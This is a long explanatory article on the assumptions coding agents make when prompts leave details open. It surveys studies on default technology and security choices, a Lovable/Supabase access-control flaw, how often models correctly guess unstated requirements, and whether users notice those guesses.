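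| Category | Older models' most common choice | Fable 5's most common choice |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Hosting | Vercel, 77% | Vercel, 50% |
| Page styling | Tailwind CSS, 68% | Tailwind CSS, 63% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Login | Its own code, 48% | Its own code, 64% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | Its own code, 57% |

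Across all categories, the share of features that the model wrote itself rose from 11% with Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5, partly because an agent cannot sign up for accounts. In one run it wrote its own login, explaining that "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". (Supabase is a hosted database service, and an API key is a password that one program uses with another.) The login ran entirely in the visitor's browser. It could control what the page displayed, but it could not protect data held elsewhere, because visitors can change anything that runs in their own browsers. The agent mentioned that Supabase could replace the login later. About a third of the features that the agent wrote itself came with a similar note, in the code or in its summary.

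The starter projects already had a language and usually a framework, so Amplifying's figures do not show what Fable 5 would choose for a project built from scratch. The starting point matters, since the most common choice differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) comes closer by examining finished software. It covers 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code. About 96% were web applications, and the most common technologies were React, the build tool Vite, Tailwind CSS and shadcn/ui. Some owners may have asked for React, so these results only suggest what the agents would choose unprompted.

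Agents seem to add less in established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined changes that agents proposed to existing software. It found that the libraries they used followed the norms of each language, and that the new ones they added were mostly for testing and development tools. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that models can favour particular cloud providers, and sometimes replace a service in existing code when the user has not asked for it. This habit is less benign because cloud providers charge for their services.

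### Fields nobody requested

In autumn 2026, the developer Tim Schipper asked coding agents for a small API through which other programs could store and fetch bookmarks. Each bookmark was to have a URL, a title and optional tags, and the API had to keep the bookmarks after a restart. In 69 of 83 runs, the agent added a field the prompt had not requested, createdAt, which records when each bookmark was made.

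In *Nobody asked for it*, Schipper (2026) tested 23 models in 266 runs on this task and two others: writing a tool that converts CSV tables to JSON and writing a client for an unreliable web service. All three prompts specified TypeScript because Schipper already knew that models have language preferences. When a trial prompt left the language open, the first Gemini run produced Python.

A creation date is often useful because it lets the program list the newest bookmarks first, and an owner who adds the field later cannot recover the dates of old entries. It also records when a particular person did something, which hardly matters for bookmarks but could matter a lot on a helpline's contact form. The owner might be required to mention the field in a privacy notice but not know that it exists.

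Schipper tested whether models have habits of their own by checking whether two runs of the same model agreed more often than runs of two different models. They would not if models merely followed common practice. Schipper concluded that each family of models had a recognisable set of choices. Two of the newest GPT models left the bookmark exactly as the prompt described it, so a short prompt does not always lead to unrequested fields.

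This is a test by one developer, Schipper, who designed the tasks and wrote the rules for labelling the results. Each GPT-6 model had only nine runs across the three tasks, with about three for the bookmark API, which is too few to establish a firm habit. The models also ran inside five different agent programs at different default reasoning levels, so some of a model's apparent habits may come from the program it ran in. Still, the precautions were better than in most blog posts. Each run started in an empty folder without Schipper's personal settings, and Schipper checked which model had actually answered and tried out the finished software.

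### How a default becomes the house style

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on what happens to such choices as a project grows. In *Precedent or Intent?*, they gave four agents from Anthropic and OpenAI a small task-management API to extend, and studied six choices for which their tests accepted either option, such as whether to send a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1". When the project contained no examples, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. For instance, they sent identifiers as numbers and used the shorter of two field names. The model families in Schipper's study differed more, perhaps because a whole program leaves room for larger differences than six two-way choices.

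The researchers then rewrote the existing code to use the opposite option consistently, and the agents followed it, again in 359 of 360 runs. This was partly because the instructions had asked them to follow the project's conventions. But agents also copied nearby code in four real open-source projects, where the task gave no guidance about the choice. They did so in all 945 working solutions that involved error handling and in 85% of those that involved the format of a response.

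Teams usually want agents to copy the patterns in existing code, because consistent code is easier to maintain. In a vibe-coded project, however, the copied pattern may be a default that nobody considered. If an agent happens to store identifiers as numbers on the first day, later agents will treat this as a convention, and nothing in the code shows whether anyone chose it. Each copy adds another place to edit if the team later changes the format.

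A written rule can stop agents from copying the option used in existing code. When the task stated which option to use and that it took priority over existing code, agents complied and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs. Without guidance, they never used that option. The rule only helps users who know that the choice exists. In this experiment it applied to new code, and the old code had to be changed separately.

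### Security that the prompt leaves open

Security differs from a naming convention because a poor choice, such as the MD5 hash in the login example, can work perfectly until someone attacks it.

For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati had two agents build the same web application in April 2026. It had logins, file uploads and an administrator's area. The prompts described these features but mostly let the agents choose how to secure them. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, always hashed passwords with bcrypt. Codex, running GPT-5.4, used PBKDF2 or scrypt, which are built into the programming platform. All three methods are acceptable and far better than MD5.

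The agents were less consistent about protections that nobody had mentioned. All 12 sessions blocked attempts to reach files outside the intended folder. None limited the number of password guesses, and only three rejected very weak passwords. Five automatic scanners reported no problems in any of this code, because they look for faulty lines and can't flag a missing limit on guesses.

The framework also affected security. On tests of security requirements stated in the prompts, the agents scored 92% to 96% with FastAPI but averaged 73% to 75% with Next.js. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of this gap to checks that FastAPI supplies automatically. Twelve sessions are too few for precise comparisons, and both models now have successors. Still, a user who lets the model choose the framework may also be letting it choose which safety checks are built in.

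### Who may read the table

The best-documented access failure in vibe coding involves Lovable. In 2025, it received the number CVE-2025-48757 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, explains how it worked:

1. The affected applications ran in the visitor's browser and sent requests straight to a database, often one hosted by Supabase. They had no server of their own in between to check the requests.
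2. Each request carried a key that anyone could read. This was intentional, since the key only identified the project and gave no special privileges.
3. The privacy of the data therefore depended entirely on row-level security, a set of rules inside the database that determine which rows each person may read or change. A suitable rule might let signed-in users read a row only if it contains their own user number.
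4. Many tables had no such rule, or one that was too loose. A visitor could take the page's ordinary request, change it to ask for every row, and receive the whole table. On some sites, visitors could also change the data.

Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, came across the problem on 20 March 2025 while looking at Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into webpages. A modified request returned the email addresses of about 500 people. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a scan the next day of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase, which found inadequate rules in 170 of them (about 10%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys. The scan only visited homepages, so it could have missed problems behind a login.

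Lovable added a security scanner on 24 April, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule made sense. A rule that lets everyone read everything would have passed. A month later, Palmer was still able to insert a record into Linkable's database and mark it as paid without paying. Palmer's employer competes with Lovable, so the account's tone warrants some caution. The flaw also appears in the official US record, NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

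Such an application can look finished because its owner tests it by using it as intended. Suppose the bakery's site has a table of orders. Customers should see only their own orders, the baker should see all of them, and everyone else should see none, but the bakery prompt does not mention restricting access. The customer's page requests only that customer's orders, so it looks the same whether the database enforces these rules or would return the whole table to anyone. To notice the difference, the owner would have to request data that the page never requests and check that the database rejects the request.

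When neither the user nor the model set an access policy, the database company's default applied. Supabase's default settings made each new table reachable by anyone from outside unless whoever created it added row rules. Publishing customers' phone numbers is a defect rather than an implicit assumption, but whether the bakery's weekend staff may see those numbers is a real choice that someone has to make before the rule can be correct.

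Lovable disputes the catalogue entry. According to NVD, its position is that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. That may be true contractually, but it is a weak description of who made the decision, since many customers would not have known that there was a rule to write. Palmer suggested this as a hypothesis in the first email to the company.

The problem extends well beyond Lovable's showcase in 2025. Deng and colleagues audited 200 publicly deployed applications from their collection, using AI auditors to find possible flaws and two human reviewers to confirm them. Access control was broken in 64% of the applications. In one, the login code looked up the visitor's email address and let the visitor in without checking a password, with a comment marking the check as still to be added. An owner who typed the correct password would not have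 noticed the flaw. The researchers traced 63% of all the flaws to gaps in knowledge, including security requirements that the user did not state and the agent did not infer.

Supabase (2026) has since changed the default. It originally assumed that a person would review each new table, but now acknowledges that agents create tables nobody reviews. On 30 May 2026, it began closing new tables in new projects to outside requests until someone explicitly grants access, and it scheduled the same change for new tables in existing projects for 30 October. Tables created before the change keep their old access.

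A request to a closed table now returns an error message that includes the command to open it. Supabase intends this to help agents correct themselves. However, if an agent runs the command for public access on a table with row-level security off, the page starts working and every visitor can read every row again.

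## How often the model's guess is what the user meant

Each default in the last two sections is a guess about what the user wanted. A guess is correct if the user had something in mind on that point and the code does it. It is stable if the model makes the same choice given the same prompt again, when other parts of the prompt change, or when a newer version replaces it. Suppose the bakery's owner wants customers to reserve a loaf and pay at the counter. The model's guess is stable but wrong if it interprets "order" as home delivery in every run. It might instead build a reservation form today and a delivery form next month, in which case the first guess was correct but the owner could not have relied on getting the same result again.

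Researchers can't look up what real users meant, and indifferent users had nothing particular in mind. Most experiments therefore start with a full task description, hide part of it from the model, and check the output against the hidden part. The hidden part represents the user's intention much better in some experiments than in others.

### Forty-one per cent

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models correctly guess 41.1% of the requirements a prompt leaves out. They report the same figure in the version published in July 2026. They studied the standing prompts that developers write for applications built on a language model, rather than prompts for generating code. The three tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions.

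For each task, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, and kept only those that human annotators considered important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20. A requirement counted as guessed if at least 98% of outputs met it when the prompt did not mention it. The 41.1% is therefore roughly the share of requirements that a developer could safely have left out of the prompt. The models usually met some of the remaining requirements and almost never met others.

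The models guessed 70.7% of the unstated format requirements but 22.9% of the conditional ones. Conditional requirements apply only to some inputs, like the weather warning. The nearest equivalent in software is an edge case, such as what the two-numbers function does when no pair exists.

Wrong guesses about rare cases are also hard to find by trying the program out. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs $N$ that a developer must inspect to have a 95% chance of discovering a missing requirement:

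$$N = \frac{\log(1 - 0.95)}{\log(1 - p_{relevant} \cdot p_{violated} \cdot p_{noticed})}$$

The three probabilities are that the requirement applies to a given input, that the output then violates it, and that the developer spots the violation. If a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs and the model violates it half the time, the developer must inspect 29 outputs, even if they spot every violation.

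Some correct guesses became wrong when the model was updated. When the researchers moved the same prompts between versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for it. Most correct guesses stayed correct after an update, so even the doubled risk was fairly small. Zhu and colleagues found that agents tend to copy choices already in the code, so the risk may be lower when adding to an existing project than when starting again from the same prompt.

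Stating every requirement did not reliably solve the problem. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 in one prompt the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted with each other, and the models overlooked others in the long list. An automatic search for the best subset of requirements to state worked better, improving Llama 3.3's accuracy by 3.8% and shortening the prompts by 41% to 45%. But developers seem to be poor at choosing which requirements to state, since the models would have met 65.2% of the requirements in real developers' prompts anyway. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may cope better with long lists.

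### Ten samples, one wrong reading

Some tools, including ClarifyGPT, ask a clarifying question only when several programs generated from the same prompt behave differently. This can fail because a model may interpret a vague prompt the same way every time. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse, and in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* they measured how often it happens.

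One of their tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the task's tests accept only the largest whole number. Both readings are reasonable, and repeating the prompt gave no sign that there was more than one.

Their procedure for detecting collapse works as follows:

1. Give the model the same description up to ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
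2. Run each program on the same set of inputs.
3. Group together the programs that return the same output for every input.
4. Stop if a second group appears, because the model has produced more than one interpretation. If all ten programs fall into one group, the answers have collapsed.
5. Run the benchmark's own tests on that group. If the programs pass, the collapse is benign. If they fail, it is "detrimental".

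A user with a vague prompt can do the first four steps but not the fifth, because nobody has written tests for the intended reading. The user therefore cannot tell benign collapse from detrimental collapse.

The researchers applied this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, using 378 short Python tasks from MBPP. They compared the original descriptions with versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Unclear descriptions made the models less consistent on average, so disagreement between programs is a useful warning. But on 50% to 73% of the unclear tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs still behaved alike.

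Many of these programs were wrong. With the original descriptions, GPT-4.1-mini settled on a wrong answer in 11.1% of tasks. This rose to 23.0% when the descriptions were ambiguous, 32.3% when incomplete and 49.7% when contradictory. Across all three models, the rate rose from 10–11% to between 23% and 55%. The contradictory descriptions are the least relevant to vague requests, because the model has to break one of the instructions and the tests accept only one choice.

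The effect was smaller on HumanEval, and it disappeared on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. Both include sample inputs and outputs, which can make up for an unclear description. On LiveCodeBench, the models consistently gave the same wrong answer in 18% to 32% of tasks even with the original wording, probably because the problems are hard. A consistent wrong answer can therefore come from a lack of skill as well as a wrong assumption.

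Taking more samples helps, but it quickly becomes expensive. Suppose there is a probability $\epsilon$ that a new sample behaves differently from the others. Then $k$ samples all agree with probability $(1-\epsilon)^k$. To rule out a given $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, this probability must be no more than $\delta$, which gives

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil$$

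If ten samples all match, the chance that the next one will differ could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 1% takes about 300 matching samples per task, which would cost more than $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the user would know only that the model nearly always makes the same choice, and that choice could still be wrong.

### Unique but unsorted

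Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured how often code passes a visible test but breaks a requirement that the prompt left out. They wrote complete prompts for 49 Python problems from HumanEval+. They then removed all the constraints from each prompt at once and turned each constraint into a hidden test. The visible test checked only what the shortened prompt still said.

In one problem, the full prompt is to return the unique values in a list, sorted in ascending order. The shortened prompt is "Return the unique elements in a list." The visible test checks that duplicates are gone, and the hidden test checks the order. Every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden one.

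The researchers call their measure the intent violation rate. For each problem, it is

$$IVR = \frac{\text{solutions that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one}}{\text{solutions that pass the visible test}}$$

They averaged this over the problems, with five solutions per problem from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and had a violation rate of 54.5%. GPT-4.1 passed them 92.7% of the time and had a violation rate of 63.5%. With so few problems, the difference between the models could be due to chance.

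For each model, the solutions to a problem that passed the visible test usually either all violated a hidden requirement or none did. This was true of 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Claude and 42 of the 46 that counted for GPT-4.1. The models also tended to fail on the same problems, with identical violation rates on 41 of the 45 problems that counted for both, according to the published results for each problem. At least for these two models, generating the code again or switching to the other model would rarely have helped.

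A model can meet a hidden requirement without inferring anything about the user. A second problem asks for the prime factors of a number and has the same hidden requirement of ascending order. Every solution met it; the usual method of factorisation divides by small numbers first, so the factors come out in order.

The violation rates of 54.5% and 63.5% probably overstate how often models misjudge ordinary requests, because nobody could have guessed some of the hidden rules. One shortened prompt asks for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters, while the full version adds that a string without any letters should be reversed. Another problem requires sorting a list in ascending or descending order depending on whether the sum of its first and last elements is odd or even. Sorting unique values is closer to a real unstated preference, but a user might have wanted to keep the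 original order. Haing and colleagues acknowledge that one annotator decided what counted as intent. The all-or-nothing pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

### Writing the rules down

In the experiment by Onagh and Nayebi described earlier, people supplied the missing information themselves. With free prompting, an average of 21.54 out of 33 tests failed. The light template barely helped, but the demanding one reduced the average to 11.38.

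The improvement was largest where the model would otherwise have had to infer a rule. The failure rate for what the researchers call unsupported assumptions fell from 58.3% with free prompting to 23.6% with the demanding template. For rules that must hold in every valid result, it fell from 92.7% to 31.5%. Specifications that included such rules, or listed what the program must not do, were among those most strongly associated with passing tests.

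Still, only one of the 72 submissions passed every test, perhaps partly because participants did not tell the model everything they had written down. On average, those with the demanding template mentioned only 60% of its contents in their prompts.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The groups differed clearly in a direct comparison, but in a model that adjusted for other factors, the demanding template's advantage lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The template also made people think the problem through before prompting, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that thinking from the effect of the written text.

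Participants who prompted freely overestimated their score on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points, while those who used the demanding template underestimated theirs by about 22.

### When a shorter prompt did better

Leaving information out of a prompt does not always make the code less correct. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, removed one constraint at a time from programming problems and tested ten models. The average share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, which has short descriptions, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench.

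The small net change on LiveCodeBench combined larger gains and losses. When a constraint was removed from the prompt, each model solved an average of 29 problems it had previously failed, and failed 39 it had previously solved. In a separate test that kept the constraints but replaced precise words with vaguer ones, there were 41 gains and 43 losses.

Akli and colleagues attribute the gains to misleading cues in the original prompts, which lead a model to reproduce a familiar solution to a different problem. In one problem, the task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The correct method is to double the total length of the roads and subtract the longest route between any two cities. The original prompt gave a maximum road length of a billion and included a warning about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store). Given this prompt, a model subtracted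 the longest single road and got 14, but the correct answer was 11. Without the limit on road length, it used the correct method.

Another problem involves exchanging each country's currency for the next country's. A model worked backwards through the countries and got the wrong total. When the prompt used the words "resources" and "entities" instead, the model worked forwards and got the right total. The researchers suggest that the word "currency" had triggered a pattern from finance. In other cases, the model's method was already right, and removing a constraint only stopped it from misreading the input format.

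These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results were known, and each model produced only one answer per prompt. The researchers' main evidence that the cues are real is that at least two models improved, and none got worse, on 47 problems. But a rough calculation shows that coincidence could account for much of this. If each model's improvements after a constraint was removed had fallen on random problems, two or more models would have improved on about 31 problems. The actual number was 27, including problems on which another model got worse. For vaguer wording, the number expected by chance is about 58, and the actual number was 69. The researchers call the study exploratory and accept that some improvements could be coincidental.

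Even if the effect is real, it concerns correctness on a benchmark, which is different from matching what a user meant. The tests stayed the same when the prompt changed. The shortest trip is 11 whether or not the prompt limits the length of a road, so deleting the limit removed a hint (in this case a bad one) without changing the goal. Removing "pay on collection" from the bakery prompt, however, would change which websites are acceptable, and there is no hidden reference solution to show which one the owner wants. A program can also fail the benchmark's test, as one that returns the largest decimal does, and still be what another user had in mind.

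The study suggests that users can leave out details that don't affect the result, and that sample inputs and outputs can make up for gaps in a description. It doesn't show that users should say less about what they want.

### What "meal planner" tells a model

A model can infer a lot about what to build from a single familiar word. One task in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* was designed with this in mind. In the study, 100 students tried sample applications and then prompted a model to reproduce or extend them, without seeing any code. Two tasks involved recognisable kinds of software, including a meal planner. For the third, the researchers built a small application whose behaviour was easy to observe but whose labels deliberately gave no clue to its purpose.

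A student who asks for a "meal planner" will probably get a list of dishes and a way to assign them to days without having to describe either. The study's planner was more specific: it covered a weekend and checked the chosen meals against a budget and nutritional targets, using each meal's cost, calories, protein and sugar content. A model might well leave out the budget if the student didn't mention it, and the result would still look like a complete meal planner. For the opaque application, the model had no familiar product to copy, so students had to describe each feature.

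The researchers expected writing skill to matter more for the opaque application, but the results did not support this. The correlation between writing skill and performance was 0.24 for that task, 0.25 for adding features to a familiar application and 0.15 for reproducing one. This is only an indirect test of how much a familiar name helps, because the applications differed in more than their names. A direct test would give the model the same description twice, once with a familiar name and once without.

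## Whether users notice the assumptions

A wrong guess does little harm if the user spots it at once and asks for a change. A user notices an assumption when they realize that the model made a choice and could have chosen differently.

Users can see the result of an assumption without noticing that the model made one. The bakery's owner sees the cream background every time the page loads, but may never think of it as a choice. Users don't need to understand the code to notice an assumption, and understanding it doesn't guarantee that they will. An owner who knows no JavaScript but wanted customers to collect their bread will notice that the form asks for a delivery address, while a programmer can follow every line that saves an order and never ask whether it should go somewhere else. Users can also find a bug without noticing the assumption that caused it. An owner who receives no orders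 may blame the email provider and not realise that the site keeps each order in the customer's browser. Users can notice assumptions that cause no problems, too.

### What noticing requires

Users who don't read the code can notice a choice unaided only if it has a visible effect, they come across that effect while using the program, and they know the program could have done something else. The table applies these conditions to some of the bakery site's choices. The entries are reasoned guesses.

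| Choice | Visible effect | When the owner would meet it | Does the owner know an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large photograph at the top | Yes | On opening the page | Perhaps not, if other bakeries' sites look the same |
| "Family-run since 1987" | Yes | On reading the page | Yes, the real year |
| Collection on Mondays | Yes | On trying to order for a Monday | Yes, the shop is shut |
| No allergen list | Only a gap | On looking for one | Yes, if the shop labels its products |
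| Orders saved in the visitor's browser | Only on other devices | On looking for an order placed elsewhere | Probably not |
| Who may read the orders | None in ordinary use | Never | Probably not |
| React as the framework | Hardly any | Never | Probably not |

An ordinary test can miss the fault in the fifth row. Suppose the site has a page where the owner can view orders. If the owner places a trial order on a laptop and then opens that page in the same browser, the order appears because both pages read that browser's storage. The fault shows up only if the owner orders on a phone and then checks on the laptop. The access rules are even harder to notice, as the Lovable case showed.

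More testing helps only if the user would recognise the effect of the assumption. In the example using Yang and colleagues' formula, a developer who spots every violation must inspect 29 outputs to find a missing requirement, while one who spots only a quarter of them must inspect 119. The formula also assumes that the developer has some chance of noticing each violation, so that enough inspections will eventually reveal the problem. An owner who doesn't know that orders could go anywhere else still won't notice the assumption after inspecting 119 outputs.

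### Few direct measurements

To measure directly whether users notice a model's assumptions, researchers would need to list the assumptions in a generated program, then ask the person who wrote the prompt which ones they were aware of before revealing any. Such studies seem to be rare.

The closest evidence comes from *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), which tested a tool that shows users what a language model contributes to a collaboration. Participants were surprised by what they saw. One remarked on "how much the tool was making decisions without me explicitly stating them", and another had never given much thought to how the model produced its responses. This suggests that they had overlooked many of the choices before using the tool. But the evidence is a handful of comments, none of which mentions code, and it does not show what share of the choices people had missed.

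*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) examines a similar question about programming. Participants did open-ended tasks, such as controlling who may see which academic papers on a website, once with Claude Code and once with Aporia, one of several tools that highlight design decisions. The study compares how well they could find and describe those decisions with each tool. All participants had some familiarity with Python and AI agents, so the study does not cover vibe coders who have never programmed.

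Users notice some of these choices. In *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026), users of GitHub Copilot described "unasked changes", including cases where it did more than they had asked or forced them to follow a single approach. Such complaints can't show how often users notice, because nobody complains about a choice they missed.

Studies in which experts look for faults have the opposite problem. *FlowCheck* (2026) found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application, when three systems built and then modified four web applications. The researchers checked the saved code against expectations they had written down before generating anything. Few vibe coders prepare such a list, so they might well have missed some of these failures.

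### A glance and a test run

Most of the remaining evidence concerns how people check generated software. Sarkar and Drosos analysed five videos in detail, about eight and a half hours in total. The programmers in them skimmed new code rather than reading it line by line. They jumped between function names and comments, and judged a change partly by the size of the green and red areas that mark added and deleted lines. One programmer accepted a large set of changes within two seconds. The programmers then tried the application in the browser.

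A quick scan can show whether the model did what the programmer asked. It is less suited to finding choices the programmer never thought about, because programmers who scan quickly mostly look for things they already expect. The choices that the programmers did catch were often visible on the screen. For example, the creator of a site for job applicants removed a completion-rate box that the model had added, and noticed that there was no login button.

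Users can miss or accept a model's choice even when it is plainly visible. In another video, a user building an exchange-rate application asked for historical rates, and the model added a date picker for a single day. The user had wanted a range of dates but had not said so, found the result satisfactory and carried on. Later the user explicitly asked for a date range in another part of the application, but the new code still fetched only one day. The user then blamed the earlier choice. The recording doesn't show whether the user had overlooked the difference at first or had noticed and accepted it.

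Users would more easily notice that a model had made a choice if they saw more than one version, but they seldom ask for a second. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines seven recorded coding sessions and 13 videos in which people discussed vibe coding. In all seven sessions, the coders accepted or refined the first result instead of asking for another. Only one person, in a discussion video, recommended giving the same prompt to two tools and picking the better result. Some of this behaviour may have been for show, since one coder told viewers that they were "just full out vibe coding" and would accept everything without reading it.

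Ordinary chat logs give similar evidence. For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) read 500 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024, and saw few in which users repeated a prompt. They also cite older research on spreadsheets, in which people were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a correct one, and became more confident merely from seeing the spreadsheet produce values. However, when a user says nothing about a choice the model made, the logs don't show whether the user missed it or was content with it.

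In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, vibe coders rated statements about their own habits from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For "Sometimes I feel confused about what the AI understood from my prompt", the median was 4 among people without programming training, 3 among novices and 4 among professionals. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.892), although the survey was only large enough to detect medium-sized differences reliably. All three groups had a median of 4 for a statement about usually running the code once to see if it works.

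Users who feel this kind of confusion may suspect that the model misunderstood them without knowing on which point. The answers are also hard to interpret as a measure of whether users notice assumptions, because someone who overlooked every assumption would have no reason to feel confused.

### Mismatches on the screen

People do notice mismatches when the result is mainly visual and they have time to use it. In *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding* (Zeng, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 78 computer science students spent a week building interactive charts on topics they chose, mostly by prompting. In a questionnaire afterwards, they generally agreed that the first results often did not fully match what they had intended. When describing their difficulties, 43.6% mentioned misunderstandings by the model or the effort of writing a suitable prompt, and 25.6%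 mentioned confusing interaction logic.

The conditions were unusually favourable for noticing the model's assumptions. The students knew about interactive charts, had picked their own subjects, and saw most of the model's choices every time they opened the page. But they could report a mismatch only if they had intended something else, so the questionnaire does not cover choices on which they had no view. It also does not cover wrong choices that looked right.

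In one project, the agent made a choice that was easy to miss even on a chart. A student built a dashboard of crime and population in New York, with a filter for the years. Narrowing the period from 2006–2024 to 2013–2014 reduced the largest value from about 302,000 to about 34,000, but the agent's code rescaled every district's colour to fit the new maximum, so the map looked much the same. Rescaling is defensible if the aim is to compare districts within a period, but it misleads anyone comparing periods. A user who relied on the colours alone would conclude that little had changed.

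### A sales target that seemed out of reach

The strongest evidence that some wrong choices are nearly impossible to notice comes from tools for "what-if" analysis, which let a user change inputs and see a predicted outcome. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 questions each about business data. For each question, the model had to write code that trained a predictive model on the data and displayed the result with sliders and charts.

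Some failures were obvious because no working interface appeared. This happened in 17.3% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.7% with GPT-5 and 44.7% with GPT-4o. But of the interfaces that did work, between 35.5% and 81.9%, depending on the model, got at least one part of the question wrong. Models misrepresented the objective, such as maximising an outcome or reaching a target, in up to 77.5% of the cases where the question had one, and constraints in up to 58.2% of the cases where it had them.

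These rates are approximate. An automated judge compared each program with a reference interpretation, and it agreed with human scoring on 90% of a sample of 40. Agreement was lowest for objectives, so the 77.5% figure is the least certain. The questions were also ambiguous. The two people who wrote the reference interpretations initially disagreed on 179 of the full set of 405, so some of the interfaces scored as wrong may have followed another reasonable reading.

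One question was how far paid views and Google impressions would have to rise for sales in one division to exceed $950,000, counting only weeks with fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions. GPT-5 produced a complete interface with sliders, summary cards and a heatmap. It reported that the target was unachievable and that the highest possible prediction was $933,027. Gathani and colleagues' own system, given the same question, found increases that led to a prediction of $1,253,612.

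The code applied the limit on affiliate impressions only when calculating the starting values, and trained the predictive model on all the division's weeks. This was a plain error, because the question had stated the limit. The code also tried only a fixed grid of increases, which suited the data so poorly that predicted sales barely moved. The question had not said how to search, so the grid was closer to an implicit assumption.

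The user would have seen the effect of these choices immediately, because it was the main message on the screen. But the message looked like a fact about the business, and nothing suggested that a different search would have given a different answer. The comparison shows that choices buried in the code could reverse the conclusion. It does not prove that the company could have reached its target, because the second system's answer is also only a prediction, from a model trained on different weeks.

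Gathani and colleagues say that only reading the code line by line would have exposed the faults. That may be slightly too strong, since a heatmap showing almost no change in sales might have made an experienced analyst suspicious. The researchers did not test the interfaces with users.

### Putting the analysis in writing

Their remedy was to add a written specification between the question and the interface. It works in two stages:

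1. A model translates the question into a short specification with named fields, including the outcome, the objective, the constraints and the part of the data to use.
2. A compiler turns the specification into an interface by fixed rules, so the same specification always gives the same interface.

The specification did not stop the models from misreading questions. Only 637 of 1,215 specifications (52.42%) were correct, and 520 of the 578 faulty ones would still have produced a working interface. However, a dropped constraint now appeared as a missing field, which a person could find by comparing the specification with the question. After people identified the type of error, the model received an explanation and some worked corrections, then tried again. This raised the share of correct specifications to 80.42%, though some repairs damaged neighbouring fields.

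The models could not replace the human checkers. They correctly judged whether a specification contained an error 64.06% of the time, and they were poor at identifying the type of error.

Some of the errors would be easier for a user to notice than others. One question was about how a change would affect both overall views and sales, but the interface showed only sales, so a user who remembered the question could spot the gap. Another was about which five variables best predicted an outcome. The specification had minus five instead of five, so the interface listed the five worst predictors in a ranking that looked normal.

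Trained coders who had a reference interpretation found the errors. Gathani and colleagues did not test whether ordinary users could find errors by reading a specification. The compiler also fills in defaults for fields that the specification omits, so a user could check every line and still miss an assumption in those defaults.

### One application or two

If people need to know an alternative before they can recognise a choice, their judgements should change when they see two versions of the same application. *From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. In September 2025, the researchers had Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio each build applications from the same 96 prompts. Raters tried and scored two applications separately, then compared them side by side. The analysis covers 205 raters and 1,071 comparisons in which both applications loaded.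 The table shows the percentage of comparisons each platform won.

| Platform | Ease of use, rated alone (1–5) | Ease of use, compared | Trust, compared | Visual appeal, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebase Studio | 3.68 | 42.5% | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| Bolt | 3.81 | 31.7% | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Replit | 3.85 | 26.0% | 22.7% | 28.9% |

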